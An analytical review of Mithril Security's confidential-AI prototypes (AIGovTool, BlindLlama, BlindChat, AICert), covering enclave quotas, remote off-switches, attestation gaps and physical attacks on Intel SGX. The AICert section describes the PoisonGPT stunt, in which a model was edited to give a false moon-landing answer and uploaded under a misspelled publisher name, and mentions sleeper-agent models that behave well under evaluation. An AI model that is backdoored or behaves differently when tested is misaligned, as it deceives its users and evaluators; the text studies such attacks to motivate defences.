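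The first design is probably the one Mithril built. Mithril Security says that the off-switch can block all future use "with immediate effect", and that any further queries will fail once the custodian server is down. Neither would be true if the enclave kept its own count and still had budget left. The nine-step cycle is also less explicit than the account of the demonstration. In step 6 the enclave verifies the budget, but this could include getting the current figure from the custodian server.

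Some evidence supports the second design. Mithril lists a message to the custodian server as a separate, occasional step, which would be a little odd if the enclave were already contacting that server before each query. Mithril is also inconsistent about when the custodian sets the budget. In one passage, the custodian sets it before shipping, which would make sense if the number were stored with the enclave software. In another, the custodian sets it when starting its own server, which fits a budget stored there.

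The enclave could also combine the two approaches, keeping the count itself but refusing to run the model unless the custodian server responds. The seventh X-ray would still fail, so the off-switch would work as quickly as it does when the enclave asks before every query.

Asking the custodian before every query amounts to counting locally with a budget of one. If the custodian grants budgets of B queries at a time, the enclave has to contact it about once every B queries, and the borrower can get at most B answers after the switch-off. The custodian can choose B to suit the risk, perhaps 1,000 for a medical classifier and one for a model that could help with cyberattacks.

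One drawback of frequent checks is delay. In Huynh's timings, the face-recognition model Facenet took 46 milliseconds to run in an enclave. A message from Europe to the United States and back takes around 100 milliseconds, so if such a model had to ask permission for every query, each one would take about three times as long for a user on the other side of the Atlantic. For a chatbot that takes several seconds to write an answer, the delay would be barely noticeable.

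Reliability is a more serious drawback. The off-switch works by withholding permission, and an enclave can't distinguish a deliberate shutdown from a power cut or a broken cable. A hospital that relied on the model would therefore lose it whenever the startup's server had a fault. The design is necessary for security because the borrower controls the network. If the enclave needed a "stop" message to shut down, the borrower could block it. With AIGovTool, a borrower who cuts the connection loses access to the model.

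The off-switch only stops the enclave from answering. None of the nine steps deletes the weights, which presumably stay in the enclave's encrypted memory until somebody shuts the enclave down. The borrower's machine keeps working and can run any other model.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a switch that would control the chip itself. Each AI chip would contain thousands of independent "security blocks", so an attacker with physical access couldn't get round the system by defeating just one. Each block would use public key cryptography to check that a license to use the chip was authentic. It would also generate a random number, called a nonce, that each license had to match, so the chip's owner couldn't reuse an old license.

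Both designs switch off by default unless they have permission to keep running. AIGovTool's switch would let a company withdraw one model from one customer, while Petrie's would let whoever issues the licenses stop a chip from running any model, including one that its owner had stolen or trained. Petrie's design would require new chips, although Petrie expects that manufacturers could build the blocks from standard circuit components with existing processes. AIGovTool ran on processors already on sale, and FLI considered this a major attraction of such tools, since many could work on "existing and widely deployed hardware".

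### What the quota measures

The custodian wanted to know how much computing the borrower was doing, but the prototype counted queries. For COVIDNet, computing is proportional to the number of queries, because every query is the same size and takes the same amount of work. In Mithril Security's *Confidential medical image analysis with COVID-Net and BlindAI*, every X-ray goes into the model as a 480 by 480 image with three color values per pixel, or 691,200 numbers.

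A language model is different, because one query might be a short question and the next an entire book. A borrower with a budget of five queries could put hundreds of questions into each. A quota for a language model would have to count tokens or measure computing in some other way. This looks like a fairly easy change, since the enclave receives the full text of every query and could count the tokens.

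The quota also limited only total use. Millet later listed "rate limiting" among AIGovTool's functions, but the 2023 description mentions nothing that would prevent a user from using up the whole quota in a few seconds. The custodian could approximate a rate limit by granting a small quota each day.

A harder problem is that the custodian can infer very little about the purpose of queries from their number. Mithril and FLI were worried about people using AI for disinformation and cyberattacks, but a usage report would look the same for 100 phishing emails as for 100 birthday greetings. A sudden jump in usage might be a warning sign, but otherwise the custodian would have to learn of the misuse from another source before it knew to use the off-switch.

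The custodian could put a content filter in the enclave, where the borrower couldn't remove it for the same reason it can't remove the quota. Mithril Security mentions that custodians could customize the access policies for different uses, but the prototype limited only the number of queries. A filter would also need to work well without the custodian seeing what it blocked, because reporting blocked queries to the custodian would reduce the borrower's privacy.

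### The COVIDNet demonstration

Mithril demonstrated AIGovTool with a COVIDNet model in an SGX enclave on a third-generation Intel Xeon processor. It published two recordings, one of an end user reaching the quota and another of the end user losing access after the custodian shuts down its server.

BlindAI could already run this kind of model. AIGovTool added control over who could use the model and how often.

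The recordings are evidence that this control worked when everybody followed the rules. They are weak evidence for the three guarantees, because an ordinary server with no enclave could also refuse requests after a set limit. The enclave matters only when the borrower tries to copy the weights or remove the check, and neither recording shows such an attempt. A clip of the custodian server rejecting a modified enclave would have been more informative.

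COVIDNet was also a convenient model to test, but its weights did not need to be kept secret because they were already available online. Mithril Security links to them in its own BlindAI guide. The model was far smaller than those that worried FLI. Mithril's announcement gives no timings, so it is unclear how much the budget checks slowed the model down.

Mithril released the code under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use and modify it, including commercially. The instructions are for Microsoft Azure's confidential virtual machines with SGX. Mithril had earlier recommended Azure's DCsv3 machines for BlindAI because users then didn't need their own SGX hardware. Using Azure made AIGovTool easier to try, but it also changed the situation being tested, because the borrower no longer had the machine on its own premises.

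Ecosyste.ms records that Mithril created the code repository on 25 July 2023 and last updated it on 30 November 2023, the day of the announcement. By April 2025, seven GitHub users had bookmarked the project with a star, and nobody on the site had copied it to develop further.

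## How far AIGovTool's guarantees hold against the machine's owner

Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced AIGovTool on the same day but described its security differently. Mithril wrote that only the enclave has the key to decrypt the model and that "no one is able to extract it". FLI warned of "specific hardware attacks that need mitigation".

FLI's description was more accurate. BlindAI's threat model excluded attackers with physical access to the machine, but AIGovTool's borrower has that access. The borrower can open the server, decide which security updates to install, and spend months on an attack without the custodian noticing.

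All three guarantees also depend on the weights staying inside the enclave. A borrower who got the weights out could run them on an ordinary server, with no quota and no off-switch. The usage reports would still look normal, because they cover only the queries that go through the enclave.

Mithril called AIGovTool a proof of concept, and FLI called it a "demonstrator" that was "not necessarily deployable as is". FLI also hoped that such demonstrations would encourage chipmakers to put better protections into future hardware. But FLI suggested that the United States could lease models to its allies using AIGovTool, and such a borrower would have a government's laboratories and budget.

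### The fuse-key claim of 2024

On 26 August 2024, Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the security company Positive Technologies, announced on Twitter that he had extracted two root keys from an Intel processor. Intel burns a different pair into each processor with SGX during manufacturing. One key underlies attestation, and the other lets enclaves store encrypted data outside the processor. Anyone with a usable copy of the attestation key could forge Intel's signature on a report.

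Lauverjat replied in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?*, published by Mithril, that the keys were themselves encrypted and that Ermolov didn't have the "wrapping key" needed to decrypt them. The only affected processors with SGX were Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh, two old lines that Intel had discontinued. Lauverjat listed BlindAI as affected but told its users they didn't need to do anything.

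Intel (2024) gave much the same account, adding that the researchers had physical access to the machines, which lacked the latest security fixes and Intel's recommended settings. heise online also judged the practical significance small in *Intel encryption technology SGX*.

Lauverjat did admit that attestation on those processors now permanently depends on the wrapping key staying secret, because nobody can replace keys burnt into a chip. Many chips share the same wrapping key, but an attacker who obtained it would still have to extract the encrypted root keys from each machine separately. This fits Intel's statement that a successful attack would apply only to the individual system.

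The reply holds up for AIGovTool, whose demonstration ran on a Xeon server processor that Ermolov's finding didn't affect. Lauverjat also pointed out that Intel can revoke a compromised processor at any time, after which verifiers will reject its attestations. Revocation helps a hospital deciding whether to send another X-ray, but not a custodian whose model the borrower has already copied. Intel would also have to find out about the attack first, and the borrower would have no reason to report it.

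The episode suggests that custodians could limit which processors they accept. Attestation shows that the remote machine has a genuine Intel processor, but a borrower who supplies the machine chooses which one. Lauverjat offered BlindAI users a custom client that would reject the affected chips. A custodian could go further and accept only a short list of recent chips.

### Who has the machine

In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat SGX's protections on third-generation Xeon processors like AIGovTool's and on newer ones. The protections that can be defeated include those for the keys that sign attestations.

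Intel (2025) didn't dispute the findings, but replied that such attacks are outside the scope of what its memory encryption protects against, so it had no plans to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice about the newer processors.

The limitation had been public for more than two years when AIGovTool came out. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, explained how Intel had adapted SGX from personal computers to large servers, and which protections it had given up. Intel (2026) gives the equivalent list for its current technology:

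| Protection against hardware attacks | Original SGX | Server SGX, 2021 | Current servers, with the optional integrity mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps memory secret | Yes | Yes, with limits | Partial |
| Detects altered memory | Yes | No | Partial |
| Detects old contents put back into memory | Yes | No | No |

Intel made this trade for speed and capacity. Each of the original checks needed extra reads from memory, and on a large server their data would have taken up too much space. The missing checks are probably part of the reason Mithril's BlindAI lost so little speed inside an enclave.

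The trade-off made sense for Intel's intended customers. Johnson and colleagues describe cloud companies that want to host other people's workloads but "do not want access" to them, whereas AIGovTool's borrower might strongly want access.

More recent designs make the same assumption about the host. *C8s* (2026), an architecture for running confidential workloads across many servers, assumes that the company housing the machines will not attack the hardware, but treats its administrators and system software as hostile. This distinction is reasonable for a data center with a reputation to protect, but with AIGovTool, the custodian suspects the party that houses the machine.

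Mithril's test setup on Azure happened to avoid the problem, because a borrower who rents a machine there can't touch the hardware. A custodian could make renting such a machine a condition of the loan. Intel advises anyone relying on an enclave to consider how well the machine's owner protects it physically, and notes that owners can use their platform certificates to prove which machines are theirs. The custodian could then send the model only to machines owned by approved cloud companies.

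The borrower could no longer keep everything on its own premises, although the enclave would still hide its data from the cloud company's staff and software. The arrangement would also work less well for a loan to a foreign government, which could order a data center on its territory to let government engineers in.

How much these limits matter depends on the model's value. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the Confidential Computing Consortium's aim of making attacks not "economically or logically viable", which is a much weaker promise than Mithril's "no one". A hospital is unlikely to risk a lawsuit and hire hardware specialists to steal an X-ray classifier, so AIGovTool's protection might well be enough in that case. An attacker would have reason to put far more effort into stealing a frontier model worth billions of dollars.

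*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) recommends that claims about physical protection state which attacks the developers tested, which they mitigated and which they ruled out of scope. FLI partly did this in its caveat by acknowledging that some attacks remained. But neither announcement named them, so a prospective custodian couldn't tell from either that the borrower's physical access was the main problem.

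### What five queries can cost

With a language model, AIGovTool's count of queries can be wildly wrong as a measure of computing.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) uses a standard approximation for the work involved:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Active parameters are the ones that the model uses for each token, and the tokens include both the prompt and the answer. Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and a borrower with AIGovTool's budget of five queries:

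| Type of query | Tokens per query | Operations for five queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short question and answer | 100 | 1 × 10^14 |
| Average request | 6,000 | 6 × 10^15 |
| Very long document | 100,000 | 1 × 10^17 |

The average comes from late-2025 data on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The custodian would see "five queries" in all three cases, although the last borrower did 1,000 times as much computing as the first. The real gap could be larger, because the formula leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows quickly in long texts.

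Ordinary online AI services already keep better records. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a usage record for one request lists the input tokens, the output tokens and any reasoning tokens the model produced before answering. Anthropic also separately lists tokens read from a cache. A custodian using AIGovTool would therefore have known less about usage than a company that kept the model on its own servers.

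The enclave could produce the same records, and the custodian could trust them as much as it trusts the enclave. But detailed records would reveal more about the borrower. The length and time of every query might show, for instance, when a hospital was busy or a ministry was working late. A daily total would give the custodian most of what it needs and reveal much less.

Even tokens are an imperfect measure of usage. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) points out that different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and that the work per token depends on the model's architecture, the length of the text and how many requests the server handles together. This would be a serious problem for a regulator adding up usage across many companies, but it is a smaller one for AIGovTool's custodian, who knows which model is in the enclave and could convert its tokens into a rough amount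 of computing.

Counting operations in the hardware itself would avoid the conversion. NVIDIA's H100 chips already have counters for this, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner, because NVIDIA designed them for debugging and the owner can reach them through the chip's firmware.

### The price of a switch that fails closed

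The off-switch is the best-designed of the three guarantees. AIGovTool's enclave needed the custodian's continuing permission, and according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch is to require that permission be renewed.

This security makes the borrower's access to the model less reliable. If the custodian's server worked 99.5% of the time, which is decent for a small company, the model would be unavailable for about 44 hours a year, plus any time the connection between the two sites was down. If the custodian went bankrupt, the borrower would lose the model for good. Mithril Security had told BlindAI's auditors that it would leave availability for future work. That was easier to accept in BlindAI, where the startup running the server had good reason to keep it up, than in a product where every answer depended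 on another company's server.

Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that the two sides have time to restore a broken connection, but a longer license also means the custodian has to wait longer to shut off the model. If a license lasted seven days and the borrower renewed it every day, an outage of less than six days would do no harm, but a borrower whom the custodian had cut off could keep using the model for six or seven days.

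To enforce an expiry date, an enclave would also need a clock that the borrower couldn't set back, but the borrower controls the machine's own clock. A budget of queries or tokens is therefore easier to enforce.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* mentions a less strict version, in which a device without a valid license can still perform a basic set of safe actions. For example, a hospital's enclave might keep processing a few emergency X-rays each hour. This would suit a medical classifier better than a general chatbot, because it is hard to say in advance which chatbot requests are safe.

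Shutting down the custodian's server does not affect copies of the weights outside the enclave, other models, or an imitation that the borrower has trained on the model's answers. The borrower also keeps the answers it already has, so if the model has written a working cyberattack, the borrower can still use it after the shutdown.

The switch may also be too broad. Mithril described one custodian lending to one borrower. If several borrowers depended on the same server, shutting it down would cut off all of them, including those who had done nothing wrong. To avoid this, the custodian would need a separate server for each borrower, or a way to refuse one borrower's requests while approving the others.

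### Two designs from 2025

Petrie's proposal for off-switches inside chips and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper on confidential inference each cover some, but not all, of the functions that AIGovTool had combined in one prototype.

| | AIGovTool | Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Petrie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes, subject to the limits of SGX | Yes, and asks for physical protection for the most dangerous models | No |
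| Records use | Number of queries | Each release of the decryption key | Operations on each chip |
| Stops use | At the next query or when the budget runs out | When an enclave next needs the key | When the chip's allowance runs out |
| Stage | Working prototype | Design principles | Proposal for future chips |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic mainly add the surrounding security that a real service would need. As in Red Hat's design, the enclave receives only the key to an already encrypted model. For risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service that releases the key offline except when an enclave needs to load the model. AIGovTool couldn't do that because the server that sent out the model also had to be online to approve queries. If separate servers did these two jobs, the custodian could keep the one with the model offline and expose only the query counter.

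If the model's owner builds the enclave program, the borrower can't be sure that it matches the published source code. One solution is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file and can compare it with the one in the enclave.

Old versions of an enclave program are another risk. When someone finds a flaw in one, the key service has to stop accepting it, or an attacker could keep using it to obtain the model. This matters for software like AIGovTool, because Ecosyste.ms shows no changes to its code after launch day. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also extend the protected area to GPUs, which AIGovTool didn't use.

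For physical attacks, the paper refers to RAND's five security levels for model weights. The top two, for models with dangerous capabilities, call for enclaves that protect against physical attacks. Intel says server SGX doesn't fully provide this protection, so the paper sets the right requirement without providing hardware that meets it. Withholding a key also doesn't stop an enclave that has already decrypted the model. A check before each query could make AIGovTool's off-switch act faster, but the paper doesn't describe one.

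Petrie starts with an attacker who has physical access to the chip. Each security block in the chip has an allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises with each valid license and falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work. The allowance measures computing directly, so a borrower couldn't fit more work into it by sending longer queries.

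The blocks also contain no secret worth stealing, since they need only a public key to check a license, whereas SGX depends on secrets inside the processor. Someone attacking Petrie's blocks would have to start again with every chip, while someone stealing a model has to succeed against only one machine, because the copied weights will run anywhere. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, even by a secret project with a billion dollars.

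Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each license. This could ease an ally's fear of depending on one foreign government, a fear that AIGovTool's single custodian server does not address. But the keys that sign licenses would be a new weak point. A thief could use them to approve unlimited computing, and destroying every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips.

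Ansari says such metering inside chips still needs research and development, and cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years to deploy it widely. Ansari also argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, since nobody can make it impossible. That standard suits a usage meter or an off-switch, because an inspector who finds signs of tampering can still act. It protects weights much less, because the borrower may have copied them before the inspector arrives.

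In 2026, protecting model weights from the hardware's owner was still on the list of things the field wanted to build. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank AI security work by importance. Confidential computing came fourth, partly because it would let companies run closed models on hardware they don't own. A tamper-resistant hardware module for model weights, listed as a separate project, came eighth.

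## BlindLlama: moving from CPUs to GPUs with TPMs

BlindLlama replaced BlindAI in 2023. Unlike BlindAI, it could run a large chatbot on GPUs, but Mithril had to give up the encrypted memory of SGX to do this.

### No confidential GPU to rent

According to Millet, NVIDIA had no GPU with confidential computing available when Mithril began the redesign in mid-2023. This is nearly right, though NVIDIA did open a private preview on its H100 chip in July 2023. General access began in April 2024, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute* page. Microsoft's Azure cloud made machines with confidential H100s generally available only in September 2024, as Hande (2024) announced in *General Availability*. A startup that wanted to launch a public service in September 2023 couldn't have built it on confidential H100s.

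Mithril instead rented ordinary GPU machines and tried to lock its own staff out of them. Mithril Security's *Trust model* explains that users of a normal AI service have to trust the AI company, the cloud provider and the hardware makers. The AI company is the biggest risk, because its software handles the data directly. BlindLlama removes the need to trust the AI company, but users still have to trust the cloud provider and the hardware makers.

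Mithril Security's *Hardened systems* describes how the machine is locked down. The machine has no SSH, the usual way for administrators to log in to a remote server, and it sends few or no logs to outside monitoring services. A minimal operating system runs entirely in RAM so that confidential data isn't written to disk. A virtual TPM (vTPM) supplied by Azure proves to users that the machine started this system rather than one that allows logins.

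### One query, from build to answer

Version 1 was a hosted service in which Mithril itself ran Llama 2 70B, a large model whose weights Meta had published. Version 2, which OpenAI helped fund, was a kit that other companies could use to serve models in the same way. Suppose a startup uses version 2 to offer the smaller Llama 2 7B to a hospital. Mithril Security's *Quick tour for BlindLlama-v2 OpenAI* (2023) sets out most of the process:

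1. The startup builds two disks. One holds Mithril OS, the minimal operating system. The other holds the model and the software that serves it.
2. Mithril's scripts calculate the values that the vTPM's registers should show for the operating system, and a single "root hash" for the second disk. These go into the Python client that the hospital will install.
3. The startup uploads both disks to an Azure machine with an NVIDIA A100 GPU and a vTPM. The machine measures its software as it boots.
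4. The hospital's client asks for a quote, checks the signature, and compares the registers with its own list. If anything differs, it ends the connection.
5. The client checks that the certificate on its connection is the one the machine measured, and opens attested TLS.
6. The hospital sends its prompt and gets an answer. The client imitates OpenAI's, so a developer can switch by changing a few lines of code.

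The registers divide the work as follows:

| Register | What it records | What the client expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 3 | Firmware | Fixed values |
| 4 | The kernel, the files it starts with, and the program that loads them | A fixed value |
| 12 and 13 | Extra kernel options and system extensions | Zero |
| 15 | The root hash of the application disk | A value calculated from that hash |

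The zeros in registers 12 and 13 matter because an option passed to the kernel at startup could, for example, open an administrator's shell on an otherwise genuine system. The root hash comes from a Linux feature called dm-verity, which hashes every block of a disk, then hashes those hashes together until one is left. Changing any file, including the model's weights, changes the root hash.

The measurements also cover the machine's network rules. The published rules are looser than Mithril Security's claim that data can enter the enclave but "nothing will leave it except the output of the AI model". The host system can send DNS requests, which look up internet addresses, to any server, and attackers often hide stolen data in such requests. The rules for the application also don't limit where the reverse proxy can send data, although every prompt and answer passes through it. An attacker who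 exploited a bug in the host or the proxy could therefore send data out, and the measurements would still match.

Version 2 mainly added support for larger applications. Version 1 could load only a Docker container. Version 2 ran Kubernetes, which manages many containers as one application, and Triton, NVIDIA's software for serving models. In *Mithril Security is supported by OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant to build Confidential AI*, Huynh expected this to allow a much wider range of uses. The change also put far more code inside the part of the system that users had to trust.

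### A quote without Microsoft's signature

Step 4 didn't work properly in version 1. A client can verify that a certain key signed a quote, but it also needs proof that the key belongs to a real Azure vTPM. Mithril Security warned in its documentation that Azure had provided no signed endorsement of the key. Without one, a dishonest operator could run a TPM simulator, feed it the expected hashes, and produce a quote that looked valid. This was a fundamental gap because BlindLlama was supposed to remove the need to trust the operator.

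Huynh wrote in *Introducing BlindLlama, Zero-Trust AI APIs With Privacy Guarantees & Traceability* that "our cloud provider endorses the TPM's signature", but this was not yet true. In Mithril Security's *Quick tour*, the client printed a warning to the contrary with every answer. Mithril Security's home page for the project, *Welcome to BlindLlama!*, called the first release "not attestable" and told users not to send confidential information.

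Millet reports in *Choosing your GPU stack to deploy Confidential AI* that Azure later agreed to provide a root certificate. Mithril chose Azure for version 2 for that reason. Some other cloud providers would give the public key only to the customer renting the machine. In the hospital's case, that customer is the startup, so the hospital would have to get the key from the company it was trying to check.

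Mithril had planned full attestation for October 2023 and an "audit-ready" version 1.0 for that December. In December it instead published the code for version 2, labeled a prototype, and its *Quick Tour* still told users not to test it with confidential information. Both the early and the later documentation listed a guide to auditing BlindLlama as "coming soon". Mithril continued to cite Quarkslab's audit of BlindAI, but that audit is little evidence of BlindLlama's security because BlindLlama was a redesign from scratch.

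### BlindChat

BlindChat added a chat page to BlindLlama, so people could use Llama 2 70B from a browser without writing code. Product Hunt's *BlindChat* (2023) page gives the launch date as 24 November 2023, six days before AIGovTool.

An earlier version, BlindChat Local, ran a small model in the user's browser, which kept prompts private because they never left the device. Millet reports in *BlindChat* that it attracted more than 1,000 users in its first weeks, but it was slow, and 30% of users tried it on phones, most of which couldn't run it. The hosted version moved the computation to Mithril's GPUs. Millet called it a "showcase product" and promised to keep it free until at least January 2024.

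Millet also invited people to use BlindChat "on confidential and corporate data", and wrote that Mithril could not see, train on or leak their prompts. But BlindChat ran on BlindLlama, and BlindLlama's documentation still contained a warning to developers not to send it anything confidential. It was safer to follow that warning.

A chat page has another weakness that the Python client doesn't. The hospital can install the client once, read its code and keep that version, but Mithril's server sends the web page again on each visit, normally along with the code that checks the quote. A dishonest Mithril could therefore send one user a page that skips the check. In the summer of 2024 Millet promised a second version with "inspectable attestation", which suggests that users of the first couldn't easily examine the proof themselves.

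### What Mithril gained and lost

| | BlindAI (SGX) | BlindLlama (vTPM) | Confidential virtual machine with an H100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs on GPUs | No | Yes, on any GPU | Yes, on GPUs with the feature |
| What it can run | Models in ONNX format | Containers, later Kubernetes applications | Most ordinary software |
| Keeps out the AI company | Yes | Yes, if the lock holds | Only if someone adds a similar lock |
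| Keeps out the cloud provider's staff | Yes | No | Yes, if the attestation doesn't rely on the provider |
| Slowdown | 2% to 20% in Mithril's tests | None beyond ordinary virtualization | Usually under 5%, according to Millet |

BlindLlama ran a 70-billion-parameter model fast enough for a usable chat page, whereas BlindAI would have taken minutes to write one long answer with a model of that size.

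In moving to GPUs with TPMs, Mithril gave up protection from the cloud provider. Millet acknowledged that a dishonest provider could copy the prompts from memory. Because the provider runs the vTPM, it could also sign a false quote for a machine that Mithril had never locked. An intruder who took control of the hypervisor could do the same, and a court could order the provider to do so.

The phrase "zero-trust" in the title of Huynh's launch post was therefore a poor description. Mithril Security's *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* says that users still have to trust the cloud provider's hardware and hypervisor, and the later documentation calls the system "confidential and transparent" instead.

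That documentation also claims, more modestly, that BlindLlama offers virtually the same security, privacy and control as Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's own service for running OpenAI's models. This seems about right as a description of the goal. A hospital that already keeps its records on Azure has decided to trust Microsoft. With a finished BlindLlama, it could use a startup's model on Azure without trusting the startup as well. BlindLlama would not have helped a hospital that wanted to keep its data from Microsoft.

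### GPUs with the protection built in

A confidential GPU machine protects data from the hypervisor. *Preview Confidential AI with Ubuntu Confidential VMs and NVIDIA H100 GPUs* (Loutfi, 2024) describes the version on Azure. An AMD processor encrypts the whole virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor can't get. Data stays encrypted on its way from the processor to the GPU. Hardware firewalls on the GPU block the host from accessing a region of memory, according to Red Hat. The user can request attestation from both chips.

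BlindLlama remained useful after the first versions came out, because it could use ordinary machines with several GPUs. NVIDIA's 2024 release supported one GPU per virtual machine, and Hande recommended Azure's machines for "small-to-medium sized models". An H100 has 80 or 94 gigabytes of memory, so BlindChat's 140-gigabyte model would have fitted on one only if compressed.

Attestation was also difficult. Millet found that most cloud providers exposed only some of the processor's security features, so customers sometimes had to use the provider's own attestation service, which meant trusting the provider again. Mithril had added support for AMD's encrypted virtual machines to its operating system but had not released that code when Millet wrote.

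The new hardware also mattered for AIGovTool, which Millet hoped to extend by the end of 2024 to every GPU that Mithril's inference software supported. The vTPM version would not have protected the custodian on a borrower's own premises, because the borrower would control the vTPM. Only the confidential GPUs could have offered any protection there, and they would still have been vulnerable to physical attacks.

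By 2026, renting this protection had become fairly common. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced a preview of confidential machines with NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs in every Google Cloud region that offers the standard version. Google also made Intel's attestation service available as an independent check for some workloads, which addresses part of Millet's complaint. It published open-source software for attested TLS between a user and a model, which BlindLlama's Python client was built to provide in 2023. The AI company Cohere sells a service on similar hardware, described in its *Confidential Computing Primer*.

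Tinfoil is the closest successor to BlindLlama. It runs AI models on encrypted virtual machines with confidential NVIDIA GPUs, and its client checks the server against public source code. Drean (2025), in *How Does Tinfoil Compare to Apple Private Cloud Compute?*, points out a problem that the new hardware doesn't solve. Cloud companies sell confidential virtual machines to customers who want to log in to them. If the customer is an AI company, it can log in and read its users' prompts, even if the hardware keeps the cloud provider out. Drean is promoting Tinfoil's solution, but the point is correct, and Mithril had designed its system to address this problem two years earlier.

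Apple's approach to the same problem is probably the best test of Mithril's choice. Its Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, runs AI requests from iPhones and other devices on Apple's servers. In *Apple Announcing Private Cloud Compute*, Millet and Lauverjat guessed that it was closer to their own TPM-based system than to confidential computing, because it relied so heavily on secure startup and a separate security chip. Drean likewise reports that it doesn't encrypt the memory of the software it isolates. Apple evidently thought a locked-down, measured system was good enough for its own data centers. Millet and Lauverjat thought Mithril had an advantage, because Apple controlled both the software and the attestation keys, while Mithril never held the keys to the hardware it used.

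In 2026 Apple began running some of this work in Google's data centers, where it did add memory encryption. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists confidential NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors that encrypt virtual machines, and Google's security chip. But Apple doesn't rely on the encryption alone. It kept its ban on privileged access and its promise to publish the software for inspection, and it requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for the most sensitive components.

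BlindLlama ran in someone else's data center with only the locked-down system, and Apple's decision suggests that this was not enough for a service that promises to keep data from everyone. Mithril was right that users need protection from the AI company as well as from the cloud provider, and right about how to provide it. Relying on the vTPM alone was a stopgap. For private inference, there is now little reason to do so unless the user already trusts the cloud provider and wants a GPU without the newer protection. The lack of encryption matters much less in AICert, where Mithril used the same kind of measured machine to record how a model was made.

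## AICert: how a fine-tuning run becomes a signed record

AICert, Mithril's second prototype with FLI, runs fine-tuning on a measured machine like the one BlindLlama uses. It records which model and data went in and which weights came out, and the machine's vTPM signs the record.

### PoisonGPT

Mithril made the case for such a record with a demonstration in July 2023. *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes how they altered one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the altered model answered Yuri Gagarin, but it answered other questions normally. Huynh and Hardouin then uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, under the name "EleuterAI", without the h.

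The misspelling was the weakest part of the attack. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the real name, so the misspelling fools only people who overlook the missing letter, as Huynh and Hardouin admit. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril announced that the model was malicious, and Mithril moved the model to its own account.

The more worrying claim was that standard benchmarks wouldn't catch the change. Huynh and Hardouin report that the two models' accuracy on one benchmark, ToxiGen, differed by only 0.1%. But ToxiGen tests whether a model can recognize hate speech, not what it knows about the moon, so a change to one historical fact should hardly affect the score. The result does illustrate a real problem, since a benchmark can catch only changes to what it tests, and an attacker can change something else. It provides little evidence of how well a test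 of factual knowledge would have worked.

Aguirre and Millet later cited a stronger example, a "sleeper agent" model trained by researchers at Anthropic. It behaved well during evaluation and switched to undesirable behavior afterwards. Testing may not reveal that behavior, so an auditor would want to know what data the model was trained on.

A press account in the AI Incident Database called PoisonGPT a "proof-of-concept and promotional stunt", which seems fair. The PoisonGPT post invited readers to join a waiting list for AICert, which Mithril had already started building. Its code repository, *AICert* (2023), dates from 4 July 2023, eight days before Tech Newsday published *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation* (2023).

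EleutherAI could have stopped this trick much more simply by publishing a hash of its weights, which the doctored file wouldn't have matched. AICert was for a harder case, in which the user has the publisher's genuine file and wants proof of how the publisher made it.

### Why Bob can't check Alice's model

Huynh and Hardouin explain the difficulty with an example in *Open Source Is Crucial for AI Transparency but Needs More Tooling*. Alice says she made model M by running code C on dataset D, and she publishes all three. Bob then runs C on D himself. If he gets exactly M, he can believe her, because different code or a different dataset would almost certainly have produced a different model. If he gets a different model, he learns almost nothing, because that would probably happen even if Alice were honest.

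Some of the randomness is easy to remove. Training code uses random numbers to set starting values and shuffle the data, and Alice can publish the seeds that generate them. The GPU's randomness is harder to remove, because it adds many numbers in parallel, the order can vary from run to run, and rounding makes the order matter. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 changes nothing. If it adds the 4s first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010. Training does an enormous number of these additions, and each step starts from the weights the last one produced, so tiny differences can grow.

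Huynh and Hardouin call exact reproduction "quasi-impossible", which is a little strong. PyTorch has a deterministic mode that removes much of this variation but runs somewhat slower. Alice would have to use it from the start, and Bob would need matching hardware and software. He would also have to pay for the run. Huynh and Hardouin cite an estimate of $5 million to reproduce Llama 65B, a large model from Meta.

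They also discuss two checks that other researchers had proposed and that need less computation. In one, Alice gives Bob copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Bob picks a few short stretches, retrains from one saved copy to the next, and checks that he ends up close to Alice's weights. In the other, Bob tests whether the model has partly memorized a random sample of the data that Alice says she used. Together these checks could show that most of her account is true. But they could miss a small amount of extra data, which can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers.

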